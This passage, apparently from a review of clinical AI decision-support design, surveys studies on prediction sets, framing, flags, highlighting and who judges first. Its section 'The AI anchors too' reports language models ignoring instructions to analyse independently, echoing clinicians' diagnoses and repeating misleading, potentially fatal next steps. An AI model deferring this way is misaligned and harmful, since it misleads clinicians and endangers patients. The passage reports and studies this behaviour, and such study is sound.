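The rate is also an average over the different sets of held-out cases that a hospital might have collected. A hospital with only 99 such cases could easily have a true rate of 84% or 95%, and it would need four times as many cases to halve that margin. A designer can calibrate separately for each group of patients, but step 2 then requires at least nine held-out cases per group for a 90% target and 19 for a 95% target. With fewer, only the full list of diagnoses meets the target.

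The guarantee no longer holds when new patients differ from the held-out ones, for example because a hospital has bought a different scanner. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) measured this with photographs. Their sets contained the right label for 96% of ordinary images but only 72% of images they had distorted to look as if seen through rough glass.

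Even a set that meets its target can lead to a dangerous decision, because the method treats all omissions alike. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, give the example of sending a melanoma patient to routine follow-up. Adding a penalty for harmful actions when building the sets reduced severe errors on stored COVID-19 chest images from 4.68% to 0.54%. They could not certify a 5% limit on such errors for squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that was rare in their data.

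### Three labels or a varying number

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people recruited online. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming everyday objects photographed from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, picking the emotion in a Reddit comment, or sorting a name in a Wikipedia sentence into a category such as "politician" or "sports team".

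In each task, 50 people worked without AI, 50 always saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw conformal sets. The researchers chose the conformal target so that the sets would contain the right label about as often as the three-label lists. Participants did not see the model's ranking or probabilities. The example screen for the emotion task shows the labels in the order of the answer keys. This is very close to an equal-weight display, although the order was not shuffled.

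| Task | Labels to choose from | Average size of conformal set | Three labels against no AI (d) | Conformal set against no AI (d) | Conformal set against three labels (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 20 | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels in every task, and the differences are all unlikely to be due to chance. The gain was modest where the paper's text gives percentages. In the emotion task, participants were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels, a difference of 3.7 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 7.2). The model alone was right 67.2% of the time.

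The sets did not reliably save time. People sorting names answered faster with conformal sets than with three labels or no AI (d = 0.9 for both comparisons), but for objects and emotions the differences could easily be due to chance.

No group always saw a single label, so the trial can't show whether sets are better than a single-answer display. Most of the conformal sets' advantage over three labels came from cases in which the set had only one label. When the researchers switched to a weaker image model, which produced fewer one-label sets, participants gained much less from conformal sets. The trial therefore better supports showing fewer options when the model is confident than always showing several.

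People still made errors by following the model when its options were unranked. For objects that the model recognised badly, such as bandages, batteries and blankets, participants with conformal sets tended to do worse than participants without AI. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the finding fits the fault-tree results, in which people neglected causes missing from the diagram.

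In the emotion task, participants also chose a wrong label from a set that contained the right one in at least a quarter of cases. This minimum follows because 41% of their answers were wrong, while 92% of their answers came from the set and the set contained the right label about 92% of the time.

### One label, ten labels or a set

The trial by Zhang and colleagues did include a group that saw a single AI answer. They recruited 600 people, divided them equally into four groups and analysed 599. One group worked without AI, and the others saw either the model's most likely label with its probability, its ten most likely labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set without probabilities. The researchers sorted the labels in each set from most to least likely, so participants saw a ranked list of varying length. Of the 26 people shown sets who said they trusted the AI, half said they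 focused on the top suggestions.

Each person labelled 16 photographs and could search the full list of 1,000 possible labels. Four were ordinary photographs. The researchers had distorted the other 12 with blur, snow or frost, which made them unfamiliar to the model. "Easy" and "hard" in the table describe how well the model did on an image. The figure in brackets is how often the display included the right label.

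| Images | Average set size | No AI | One label | Ten labels | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | Not stated | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Distorted, easy | 5 or 28 | Not stated | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

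On easy images, the sets were no better than the other displays, and on easy distorted images they were the worst. They did best on hard distorted images. Compared with no AI, a set of about 30 labels raised accuracy by 21.5 percentage points, while a set of about 91 made almost no difference. Across all 16 images, accuracy was 41% without AI, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with sets. People took about 20 minutes on average, and slightly longer with ten labels or a set than with one label or none.

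The last row shows the clearest sign of anchoring on a list. A single label that was nearly always wrong lowered accuracy by about 11 points compared with no AI. Ten labels lowered it by 22, even though they included the right answer twice as often. In the row above, the ten labels included the right answer 60% of the time and raised accuracy by about 13 points. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study seem to have followed the same pattern.

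People with one label were also more willing to search for a different one. About 60% described using the searchable tree of labels to find a better match, compared with 23% and 28% in the other two AI groups.

The sets' advantage on hard distorted images is less impressive than it looks. They contained the right label far more often than the lists of ten because they were three to nine times as long, and a fixed list of 91 labels might have done just as well. The choice of images also favoured the sets, which contained the right label for 95% of the distorted images in the experiment, compared with a typical rate of about 80% for images distorted in these ways. The lists of ten contained it for 70%, which was typical. Each of the hard rows covers only ten images, and the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between images, so the published intervals are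 too narrow.

### Set size as a signal of uncertainty

Even without probabilities, the size of a conformal set gives some indication of the model's confidence. The set may contain one diagnosis when the model strongly favours it, or four when it strongly favours none. A fixed list of three gives no such indication because its length is the same for every patient.

The size of a prediction set can be a useful signal because people and models tend to find the same cases hard. In the trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, people without AI were also less accurate on the items for which the model produced larger sets. A clinic could therefore treat a large set as a reason to slow down, order a test or ask a colleague. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) makes this argument for cancer. In one of its examples, the set for a breast tumour contained three subtypes and left open the status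 of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. The set would prompt a doctor to order further tests before choosing a drug. Across the paper's tasks, the set contained the right label for 79.7% of the samples that the model's top answer got wrong. This figure does not show whether doctors would act on such sets.

Set size is a coarse signal, though. With the threshold of 0.12 from the earlier example, probabilities of 0.86 and 0.13 produce a set of two, and so do 0.49 and 0.49. Because the probabilities are hidden, a clinician can't tell these cases apart. If she treats the two listed diagnoses as equally likely, she misreads the model's probabilities in the first case but not in the second.

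The signal is most dangerous when the set has one label, because the clinician then sees only one answer. Of the 25,000 ordinary images that Zhang and colleagues processed, 56% produced a set with at most one label, and about 540 of those sets lacked the correct label. If a model gave ALS a probability of 0.95 for the woman with myasthenia gravis, her physician would see only ALS, with a statistical guarantee attached. Because conformal prediction offers alternatives when the model is unsure, it doesn't provide them when the model is confident and wrong, even though physicians need them most then.

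### Shorter sets for medical images

A designer can shorten the sets by accepting a lower coverage rate, improving the model or changing the score. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, an early experiment with people, found that sets could grow too large to help and proposed leaving some cases entirely to the expert. *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene*, a more recent medical paper on an AI system that reads eye images, compared three versions of the method with different scores and chose the one with the smallest average sets.

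*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given each image. The sets reliably included the true class but often added classes that the experts thought unlikely. If Hirt and Markman's finding about implausible alternatives carries over, these extra classes would add reading time but little protection against anchoring.

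### From image labels to diagnoses

The two lay trials show how people handle lists when they can't easily recognise the right answer. A physician often can, which makes it more important that a set contains the right answer than that it is short. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two users. The expert always recognises the right label if it is in the set, so her accuracy equals the rate at which sets contain it. The other user guesses at random from the set, so every extra label lowers his accuracy. If a set of four contains the right label 90% of the time, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 22.5%.

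Participants in the emotion task were 55% accurate, somewhat closer to the 31% or so expected from guessing among the three labels than to the 94% or so expected from perfect recognition. Radiologists and cardiologists should be closer to perfect recognition on most cases, so long sets would be less harmful for them, and sets that omit the correct diagnosis would be more harmful.

This could reverse one recommendation from the lay research. In follow-up trials, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, 2024) found that prediction sets raised people's accuracy more for some groups of items than for others. Calibrating the sets separately for each group, so that every group's sets contained the right label equally often, widened the gap. Groups that were harder for the model then needed longer sets, which helped people less. The researchers recommend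 equalising set sizes instead.

As an invented example, suppose a model's prediction sets need two labels to include the correct one 90% of the time for one group of patients, and four labels for another. Cutting the second group's sets to two labels lowers that rate to 75%. Accuracy for the second group then rises from 22.5% to 37.5% if the user guesses at random from the set, but falls from 90% to 75% if the user is an expert who always recognizes the correct label when it is there. A hospital that followed a recommendation based on lay participants could therefore harm the second group while trying to protect it.

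Physicians also have information that the model lacks, such as what the patient says and how she walks. The lay participants had only the image or text that the model had processed. They had to choose one label, lost the same amount for every mistake and could not order another test. Physicians may wait weeks for the right answer or never learn it, but participants in the trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues saw it after every choice, so they could learn how much to trust the sets.

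Some newer work on sets and expertise relies on simulation. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) use sets to choose which human labellers from a group to consult on each image. They tested this method on recorded labels for everyday photographs, so the sets could not have influenced the labellers. The study of 62 cardiologists, who read electrocardiograms more accurately with sets than with single labels, is closer to clinical practice.

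Clinicians may not want prediction sets for naming a disease. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews by Lu and colleagues in which clinicians described two other uses, ruling out conditions that would make a treatment risky and identifying patients who should stay in hospital. When ruling out a condition, the physician acts because it is absent from the set. If the condition is rare, sets for patients who have it may omit it far more often than the average error rate suggests, and the physician would then give the treatment to a patient it could harm.

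## Wording, visual emphasis and adjustable weights

The descriptions of two treatments can favour one of them even when both appear side by side in identical type and neither is marked as preferred. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same facts are worded differently. The best-known medical example is more than 40 years old, and physicians were among the people who showed the effect.

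### Survivors or deaths

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many of 100 patients would survive, and others how many would die. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, reproduce the figures.

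| Of 100 patients | Surgery: alive / dead | Radiation: alive / dead |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| After one year | 68 / 32 | 77 / 23 |
| After five years | 34 / 66 | 22 / 78 |

Overall, 75% chose surgery when they read about survivors and 58% when they read about deaths. The effect appeared in all three groups. *Puzzle*, an online retelling of what appears to be the same experiment, reports 84% and 50% for physicians alone. Its figures are less reliable than the overall ones because it calls the physicians surgeons and simplifies the design.

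McNeil and colleagues thought that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. Macchi and Zulato suspect instead that people misread the death figures. The 32 deaths after one year include the 10 during treatment, and the 66 after five years include all the earlier ones, but some readers add the three numbers and get 108 deaths among 100 patients. In a replication with 150 Italian students, a third of them in medicine, 81.3% chose surgery after reading the survival figures and 20.0% after reading the death figures.

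The researchers then gave another 90 students a version that listed deaths separately: 10 during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. Among students who read about survivors, 73.3% chose surgery, compared with 71.1% of those who read about deaths. With 45 students per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −16 to 21 points, so there could still be an effect as large as the original 17 points. But a parallel group given the old wording showed a 42-point difference, so the new wording probably removed much of the effect.

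Errors in addition can't explain every framing effect, though. In *Doctors and Patients’ Susceptibility to Framing Bias*, a mail survey, 1,431 doctors and 1,121 patients rated a new drug from a fictional trial. Some read that 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old one. Others read that 4% died instead of 6%, or that the new drug cut deaths by a third, and a fourth group read all three statements. Compared with the fourth group, people who read only that the drug cut deaths by a third had 4.4 times the odds of rating it as more effective, and those who read only the survival rates had less than half the odds. Doctors and patients did not differ significantly.

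These experiments changed the wording of a whole page, but an AI system could also word each option on a list differently. *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making* cites a case in which patients chose between two equally effective drugs. Of these patients, 57% chose the drug whose benefit was stated in relative terms, and 15% chose the one whose benefit was stated in absolute terms. A language model could easily create the same contrast by writing "cuts deaths by a third" beside one drug and "lowers deaths from 6% to 4%" beside the other.

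Framing effects are less consistent than the classic experiment implies. *Human decision-making in medicine* reports that physicians showed a framing effect when the patients had haemophilia but not when they used intravenous drugs. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions*, Siminoff and Fetting studied real decisions about additional treatment for breast cancer, involving 100 patients and physicians. They found no significant link between the framing of outcomes and the treatment chosen. However, the physicians tended to frame outcomes in similar ways, so a link would have been hard to detect.

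A designer can't avoid framing, because any wording frames the options. Showing both survival and mortality may not lead people to a choice halfway between those they would make after seeing only one. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both and people who saw only survival leaned towards surgery more than people who saw only mortality.

Researchers also disagree about whether responding to a frame is a mistake. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* argues that rational people need not always treat logically equivalent statements alike. A surgeon who tells a colleague that 90% of patients survive may be hinting that she would operate, and the colleague can sensibly take the hint. This defence is weaker when a software template uses the same wording for every patient, because the wording then reflects nothing about the individual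 patient.

### Recommending an action or flagging a risk

An AI output can tell a clinician what to do or only point out a feature of the case. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared these two kinds of output in an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 lay people. In 2021, each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants were to call the police if they believed he might turn violent, and otherwise to send medical help. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American, and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

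One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had trained to either treat the groups of men equally or favour calling the police on African-American and Muslim men. Some saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag for risk of violence when the model favoured calling the police and no flag when it favoured medical help.

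The table gives odds ratios for calling the police on African-American men compared with white men, and on Muslim men compared with men whose religion the summary did not mention. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Who decided, and about whom | No AI | Biased AI recommends | Biased AI flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
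| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Lay people, African-American men | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Lay people, Muslim men | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

If clinicians called the police on 40% of white men (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 51% of African-American men. Biased recommendations had roughly this effect on both clinicians and lay people, while biased flags had no detectable effect on either group. For clinicians judging African-American men, however, the difference between the odds ratios for recommendations (1.54) and flags (1.12) could easily be due to chance.

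Stronger evidence comes from how often clinicians followed the advice. When the biased model recommended calling the police, their odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as when it did not (1.81 to 4.40). When the same model only raised a flag, the ratio was 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33). The difference between these ratios is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

Flags seem to weaken the influence of good advice as well as bad. With the unbiased model, the clinicians' ratio was 2.74 for recommendations and 1.57 for flags. Lay people did not detectably respond to flags from either model, so flags may have prevented bias in this group by having no influence. Clinicians did somewhat better, since they followed the unbiased flags but not the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable.

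The two displays also differed in how much advice they gave. Participants in the recommendation group saw a recommendation for every call, whereas those in the flag group saw nothing when the model favoured medical help. This may explain some of the difference in results. Still, the experiment suggests that an equal-weight display could steer physicians if only one diagnosis came with an instruction, such as "refer to an ALS clinic".

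### Labelling the advice as AI

A prominent "AI-generated" label might reduce anchoring without any change to the list if clinicians were more sceptical of machines than of colleagues. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested how 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine responded to such a label. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays using written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

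Radiologists rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy for them or for the other physicians. Both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label they saw.

| Response to two pieces of wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |
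| Rejected the advice both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |

If everyone else was right once and wrong once, radiologists misdiagnosed about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians misdiagnosed about 62%. The experiment had no unaided comparison group. Wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays with abnormalities behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, where readers often overlook them.

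Gaube and colleagues mention anchoring and confirmation bias as possible explanations, but they did not record what physicians thought before seeing the advice. Their more useful result for designers is that radiologists can express doubts about AI and still follow its advice about as often as a colleague's. The experiment predates chatbots in clinics, and physicians may respond differently to an AI label now. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that the label will protect patients just because its staff say they distrust AI.

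### One highlighted drug on a list of five

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a display that showed several options but strongly emphasized one. In August 2019, 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They completed five cases without AI and 12 with simulated AI advice, which listed five drugs with scores and highlighted the top one.

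Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1). The highlighted drug was a best choice in eight of the 12 cases and a poor one in the other four. Clinicians' choices averaged 0.357 without AI, 0.384 when the highlighted drug was a best choice and 0.299 when it was a poor one. The drop to 0.299 was probably not due to chance, though the rise to 0.384 could easily have been.

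In the cases with bad advice, the researchers replaced only the top drug, so the other four drugs listed were still reasonable choices. If "reasonable" means a rating of at least 0.5, a clinician picking at random from the list would have averaged at least 0.4, well above the actual score. Showing four acceptable alternatives was therefore not enough to prevent the loss.

The design can't isolate the effect of the highlight, because the highlighted drug was also first on the list and had the best scores, and no group saw the list without the highlight. The explanations could have contributed too. When the researchers added four details from the patient's history that had supposedly led to a bad recommendation, the average score fell to 0.262. This was significantly below the score without AI, but not significantly below the scores for bad recommendations with other explanations or with none.

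Most clinicians did not follow the advice. Those not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time. Those extremely familiar with it did so 5% of the time, close to the roughly 4% expected from picking at random among 24 drugs. The second group may have distrusted the system, or some of them may have answered carelessly in a survey that recruited through social media and paid $20. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence about how a highlight affects an attentive physician.

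### Letting physicians set the weights

A treatment list can also leave the ranking to the physician. *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study from the summer of 2022 in which 22 physicians chose among five antidepressants for three fictional patients. A prototype showed each drug's simulated probabilities of remission (recovery from the depression), weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue. Each physician used three versions of the display, one per patient.

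One version showed only the probabilities, in charts and a table, with no overall ranking. Another combined them into a score, using weights that three senior psychiatrists had agreed on for that patient, and ranked the drugs by score. The third used the same kind of score and ranking, but physicians set the weights themselves with sliders, and the ranking changed as they moved them. The score for each drug was a weighted average:

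score = (sum of weight × predicted value for each outcome) / (sum of weights)

The choice of weights can decide which drug comes first. For Emma, a patient with moderate depression, the simulated chance of remission was 46% with sertraline and 39% with bupropion. The chance of avoiding sexual dysfunction was 75% with sertraline and 95% with bupropion. If the physician gives the two outcomes equal weight, sertraline scores 60.5 and bupropion 67. If she gives remission 80% of the weight, sertraline moves ahead, at 51.8 to 50.2. (This example leaves out the other outcomes and the step in which the prototype put all values on a common scale.)

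| Version | Average usefulness, from 1 to 5 | First choices revised |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities alone | 3.27 | 26.3% |
| Experts' weights | 3.41 | 15.8% |
| Physician's own weights | 4.18 | 33.3% |

Physicians rated the sliders significantly more useful than either alternative. The revision rates are weak evidence, because the software recorded a first choice in only 56 of 66 decisions. The percentages fit 6 revisions in 18 decisions with the sliders, 5 in 19 with the plain probabilities and 3 in 19 with the other alternative. The difference of one revision between the sliders and the plain probabilities is no basis for claiming that the sliders changed more minds.

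Physicians reported changing their choice in 33 of the 66 decisions, but the software recorded only 14 changes, so their reports don't settle the matter. Even if they also changed their minds in all ten decisions without a recorded first choice, at least nine reported changes did not match the record. Perhaps some physicians counted a change in their confidence or reasons.

If a larger study confirmed that sliders lead to more revisions, physicians who used them would be less anchored to their own first choices but might become anchored to the ranking the sliders produce. Once the sliders are set, the screen shows a ranked list with one drug on top, and the physician may trust that ranking more because she helped to make it. Kleinerman and colleagues argue that experts accept an AI's predictions more readily when they set the rules for combining them. That readiness would help when the predictions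 were right, but it would be dangerous when they were wrong because the sliders change only how much each prediction counts. A physician who carefully balanced remission against side effects would still reach a bad answer if the model had greatly underestimated one of the risks.

Sliders could also help a physician justify the drug she already preferred, since she can move them until it comes first. One participant said the tool "confirmed the decision I had in mind" and made them more confident. The participant's initial choice may well have been good, but the study can't show this because the researchers did not score choices as right or wrong.

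An experiment could separate these possibilities by starting the sliders in random positions and planting errors in some of the predictions. If physicians' final weights stayed close to the random starting positions, the sliders would be anchors. If physicians who had sliders accepted the planted errors more often than those who saw plain probabilities, the feeling of control would be making them less careful. The researchers would also need to record whether physicians who revised their choice switched to the top-ranked drug.

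### Colour, bars and stated confidence

The antidepressant study showed probabilities as bars, which can frame a comparison just as words can. In a chart of Emma's risk of sexual dysfunction, sertraline's bar would be five times as tall as bupropion's (25% versus 5%). In a chart of her chance of avoiding it, bupropion's bar would be only about a quarter taller than sertraline's (95% versus 75%). Even if both charts used the same colours and started at zero, the first would make the difference between the drugs much more striking. The pilot did not compare such charts, so it can't show how much they affect prescribing.

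The pilot also did not isolate the effect of visual emphasis. Only the versions with weighted scores ranked the drugs, so the version with plain probabilities lacked both the score and the ranking. The comparison between experts' weights and physicians' own weights is better controlled, because both versions ranked the drugs and used the same charts. But it tests the effect of who controls the ranking, not the effect of the colour or size in which a drug is displayed.

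Other interface studies examine which display clinicians prefer. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with eight perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. They tried three ways of explaining a simulated recommendation: a decision tree, a table with the probability of each possible action, and a description of how the case would have to differ for another action to be right.

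The perfusionists preferred the decision tree, in which a series of yes-or-no checks leads to one recommended action. That may suit an operating room, where they have little time to compare options, but it is less like an equal-weight display than the probability table is. Of the three, the description of a different case comes closest to making the user consider an alternative. The study recorded preferences and did not measure whether any of them made perfusionists more likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

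Stated confidence is harder to judge than colour or size because it can be informative. Gaube and colleagues recommend that AI tools show their confidence, citing earlier research in which people were more likely to follow sensible advice when it came with a confidence level. The physicians in their study were also less confident when their diagnoses were wrong, so a low confidence figure from the AI might have prompted some of them to look again. But a high figure beside a wrong diagnosis could strengthen the anchor. The photograph-labelling trial doesn't show which effect is larger, because its displays with and without probabilities also listed different labels.

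To isolate the effect of stated confidence, researchers would have to show the same diagnoses in the same format with and without it, and include cases where the AI is confident and wrong. They would also need to test words separately from numbers, because "likely" could mean a 55% chance or a 90% chance, and the physician has to estimate the number herself.

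## Who judges first, and what the extra thinking costs in time

A hospital could leave the AI's list as it is and change only when the physician sees it. If the physician treating the woman with the drooping eyelids writes down her own diagnosis before the AI names ALS, she has something to compare ALS with. The argument for this order is that the first idea becomes the anchor, so it should be the physician's. But her first idea may be wrong, and she may abandon a correct one as soon as the AI disagrees.

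### Seventy physicians, two orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. In the winter of 2024–25, 70 US physicians, nearly all of them internists, worked through up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 with instructions for discussing diagnoses. For each case, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

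In one group, 27 physicians could read the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chat, read the AI's analysis, and either revised or kept their answers. In both groups the AI listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood, so neither group saw equally weighted options.

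Scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did. The adjusted difference of 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6) could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. Both groups scored above the 75% that the physician-first group had scored before seeing the AI's analysis.

On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better (1.1 to 16). This was a secondary result, and the researchers tested it with a simple comparison of cases that didn't account for each physician having answered several cases. If the difference is real, anchoring could explain it, because the AI scored 87% by itself and a physician who relied heavily on it would do well.

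The trial can't show which order protects better against a wrong suggestion, because nobody planted errors in the AI's output and the main scores combine cases where it was right with cases where it was wrong. Among physicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The other group has no matching count because its physicians never recorded an unaided answer.

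### The AI anchors too

The order also affected the AI's advice. The instructions told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's list. Everett and colleagues noticed that it did not seem to do this, so they checked 58 encounters from two of the cases. When the AI had received the physician's list first, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in its supposedly independent analysis 48% of the time. When the AI had gone first, the researchers compared its analysis with lists it had never seen, from physicians in the other group, and all three diagnoses appeared 3% of the time.

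Those percentages represent 14 of 29 encounters and 1 of 29. The sample is small and the researchers added this check after the trial, but a gap this wide would rarely occur by chance.

Suppose the physician writes ALS, stroke and multiple sclerosis, and the AI returns the same three plus two more. She will probably feel reassured that a second opinion agrees with hers, although the AI may only have repeated her list.

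*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect on a larger scale, with 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight AI models. Each model first analysed a case alone, then received it again with a clinician's reasoning attached and an instruction to still do its own analysis. One version of the clinician's reasoning included the right diagnosis in its list, while the other left it out and suggested next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly propose.

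| | Model alone | After reading the expert's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| At least three diagnoses in common with the expert | 65.8% | 93.5% |
| At least three next steps in common | 20.3% | 53.8% |

The expert's reasoning made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the right diagnosis. The misleading reasoning made them 5.4 points less likely to include it, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The drop ranged from undetectable in Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points in GPT-4o, an older model. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings.

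These averages favor sharing a list with the AI, but the gain comes from cases where the clinician has already listed the right diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may partly be repeating that diagnosis back to her. Sharing a list makes results worse when she has missed the right diagnosis, which is when she most needs the AI to suggest it.

The models also repeated bad plans. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the misleading next steps that reviewers had rated potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost diagnostic accuracy in the three models on which researchers tried this. Running each case 20 times and keeping only steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%.

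A physician could commit to a diagnosis first, and the software would store it, send the model only the case, and then show both answers together. Her diagnosis could not influence the model's, although she could still defer to the model after seeing its answer.

### Writing down an answer first

Cognitive forcing designs make users think before they see or accept advice. Everett and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To trust or to think*, which argues that such designs can reduce over-reliance on AI. In the simplest version, which is also the one researchers have tried most with clinicians, users record their own answer before seeing the advice.

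An early experiment with 19 radiologists gave some support to the idea. Fogliato and colleagues, as described by Bach and colleagues, showed the radiologists an AI's reading either together with an X-ray or after they had entered a provisional diagnosis. Those who gave a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often and found it less helpful. Agreeing less often is an improvement only if it happens mostly when the AI is wrong.

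In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants (30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students) classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that became less accurate during the study. Participants read beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's label before listening. The others listened, recorded an answer and their confidence in it, and then saw the label and could change their answer.

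Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's label did not improve overall accuracy. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In that last block, participants who had answered first were less accurate (52.1%) than those who had seen the AI's label first (64.6%). This gap goes against the researchers' prediction, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 27 points, so it is weak evidence that cognitive forcing is harmful.

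Among participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer, the accuracy of unaided answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks. Yet by the end, nearly half of their final answers matched an AI that was always wrong. Their confidence in their unaided answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

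In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken, so the results there reflect more than bad advice. The task had only two possible answers, so an equal-weight display would have named both labels every time and been useless.

Two studies of clinicians who answered before seeing AI advice show how much the task can matter. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images and initially disagreed with the AI in 499. They switched to its diagnosis in 395 of these cases, and it was right in 379. They rejected its diagnosis in the other 104. In 33 of those, the clinicians were right, so the AI was wrong. In the remaining 71, the clinicians were wrong, and the AI could have been right or wrong. The clinicians were therefore fairly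 selective when they disagreed with the AI, accepting at most 33% of its wrong diagnoses (16 of 49) and at least 84% of its right ones (379 of 450).

*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) found much less selectivity among 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians in China who judged patients from voice recordings. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 39% of the time if it was right and 30% if it was wrong. A clinician who doubts the AI's reading of an ear image can look again for the feature the AI should have found. A hoarse voice probably gives her less to check, and recording her own answer first may help little if she can't tell which of the two answers is better.

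In the ear study, clinicians gave up 46 correct diagnoses, but the AI had agreed with the original diagnosis in 33 of those cases, so most of these errors can't have come from adopting the AI's answer. As with the eye cases that AMIE analysed, some answers may have changed simply because clinicians looked at the case a second time.

### A list before the first idea

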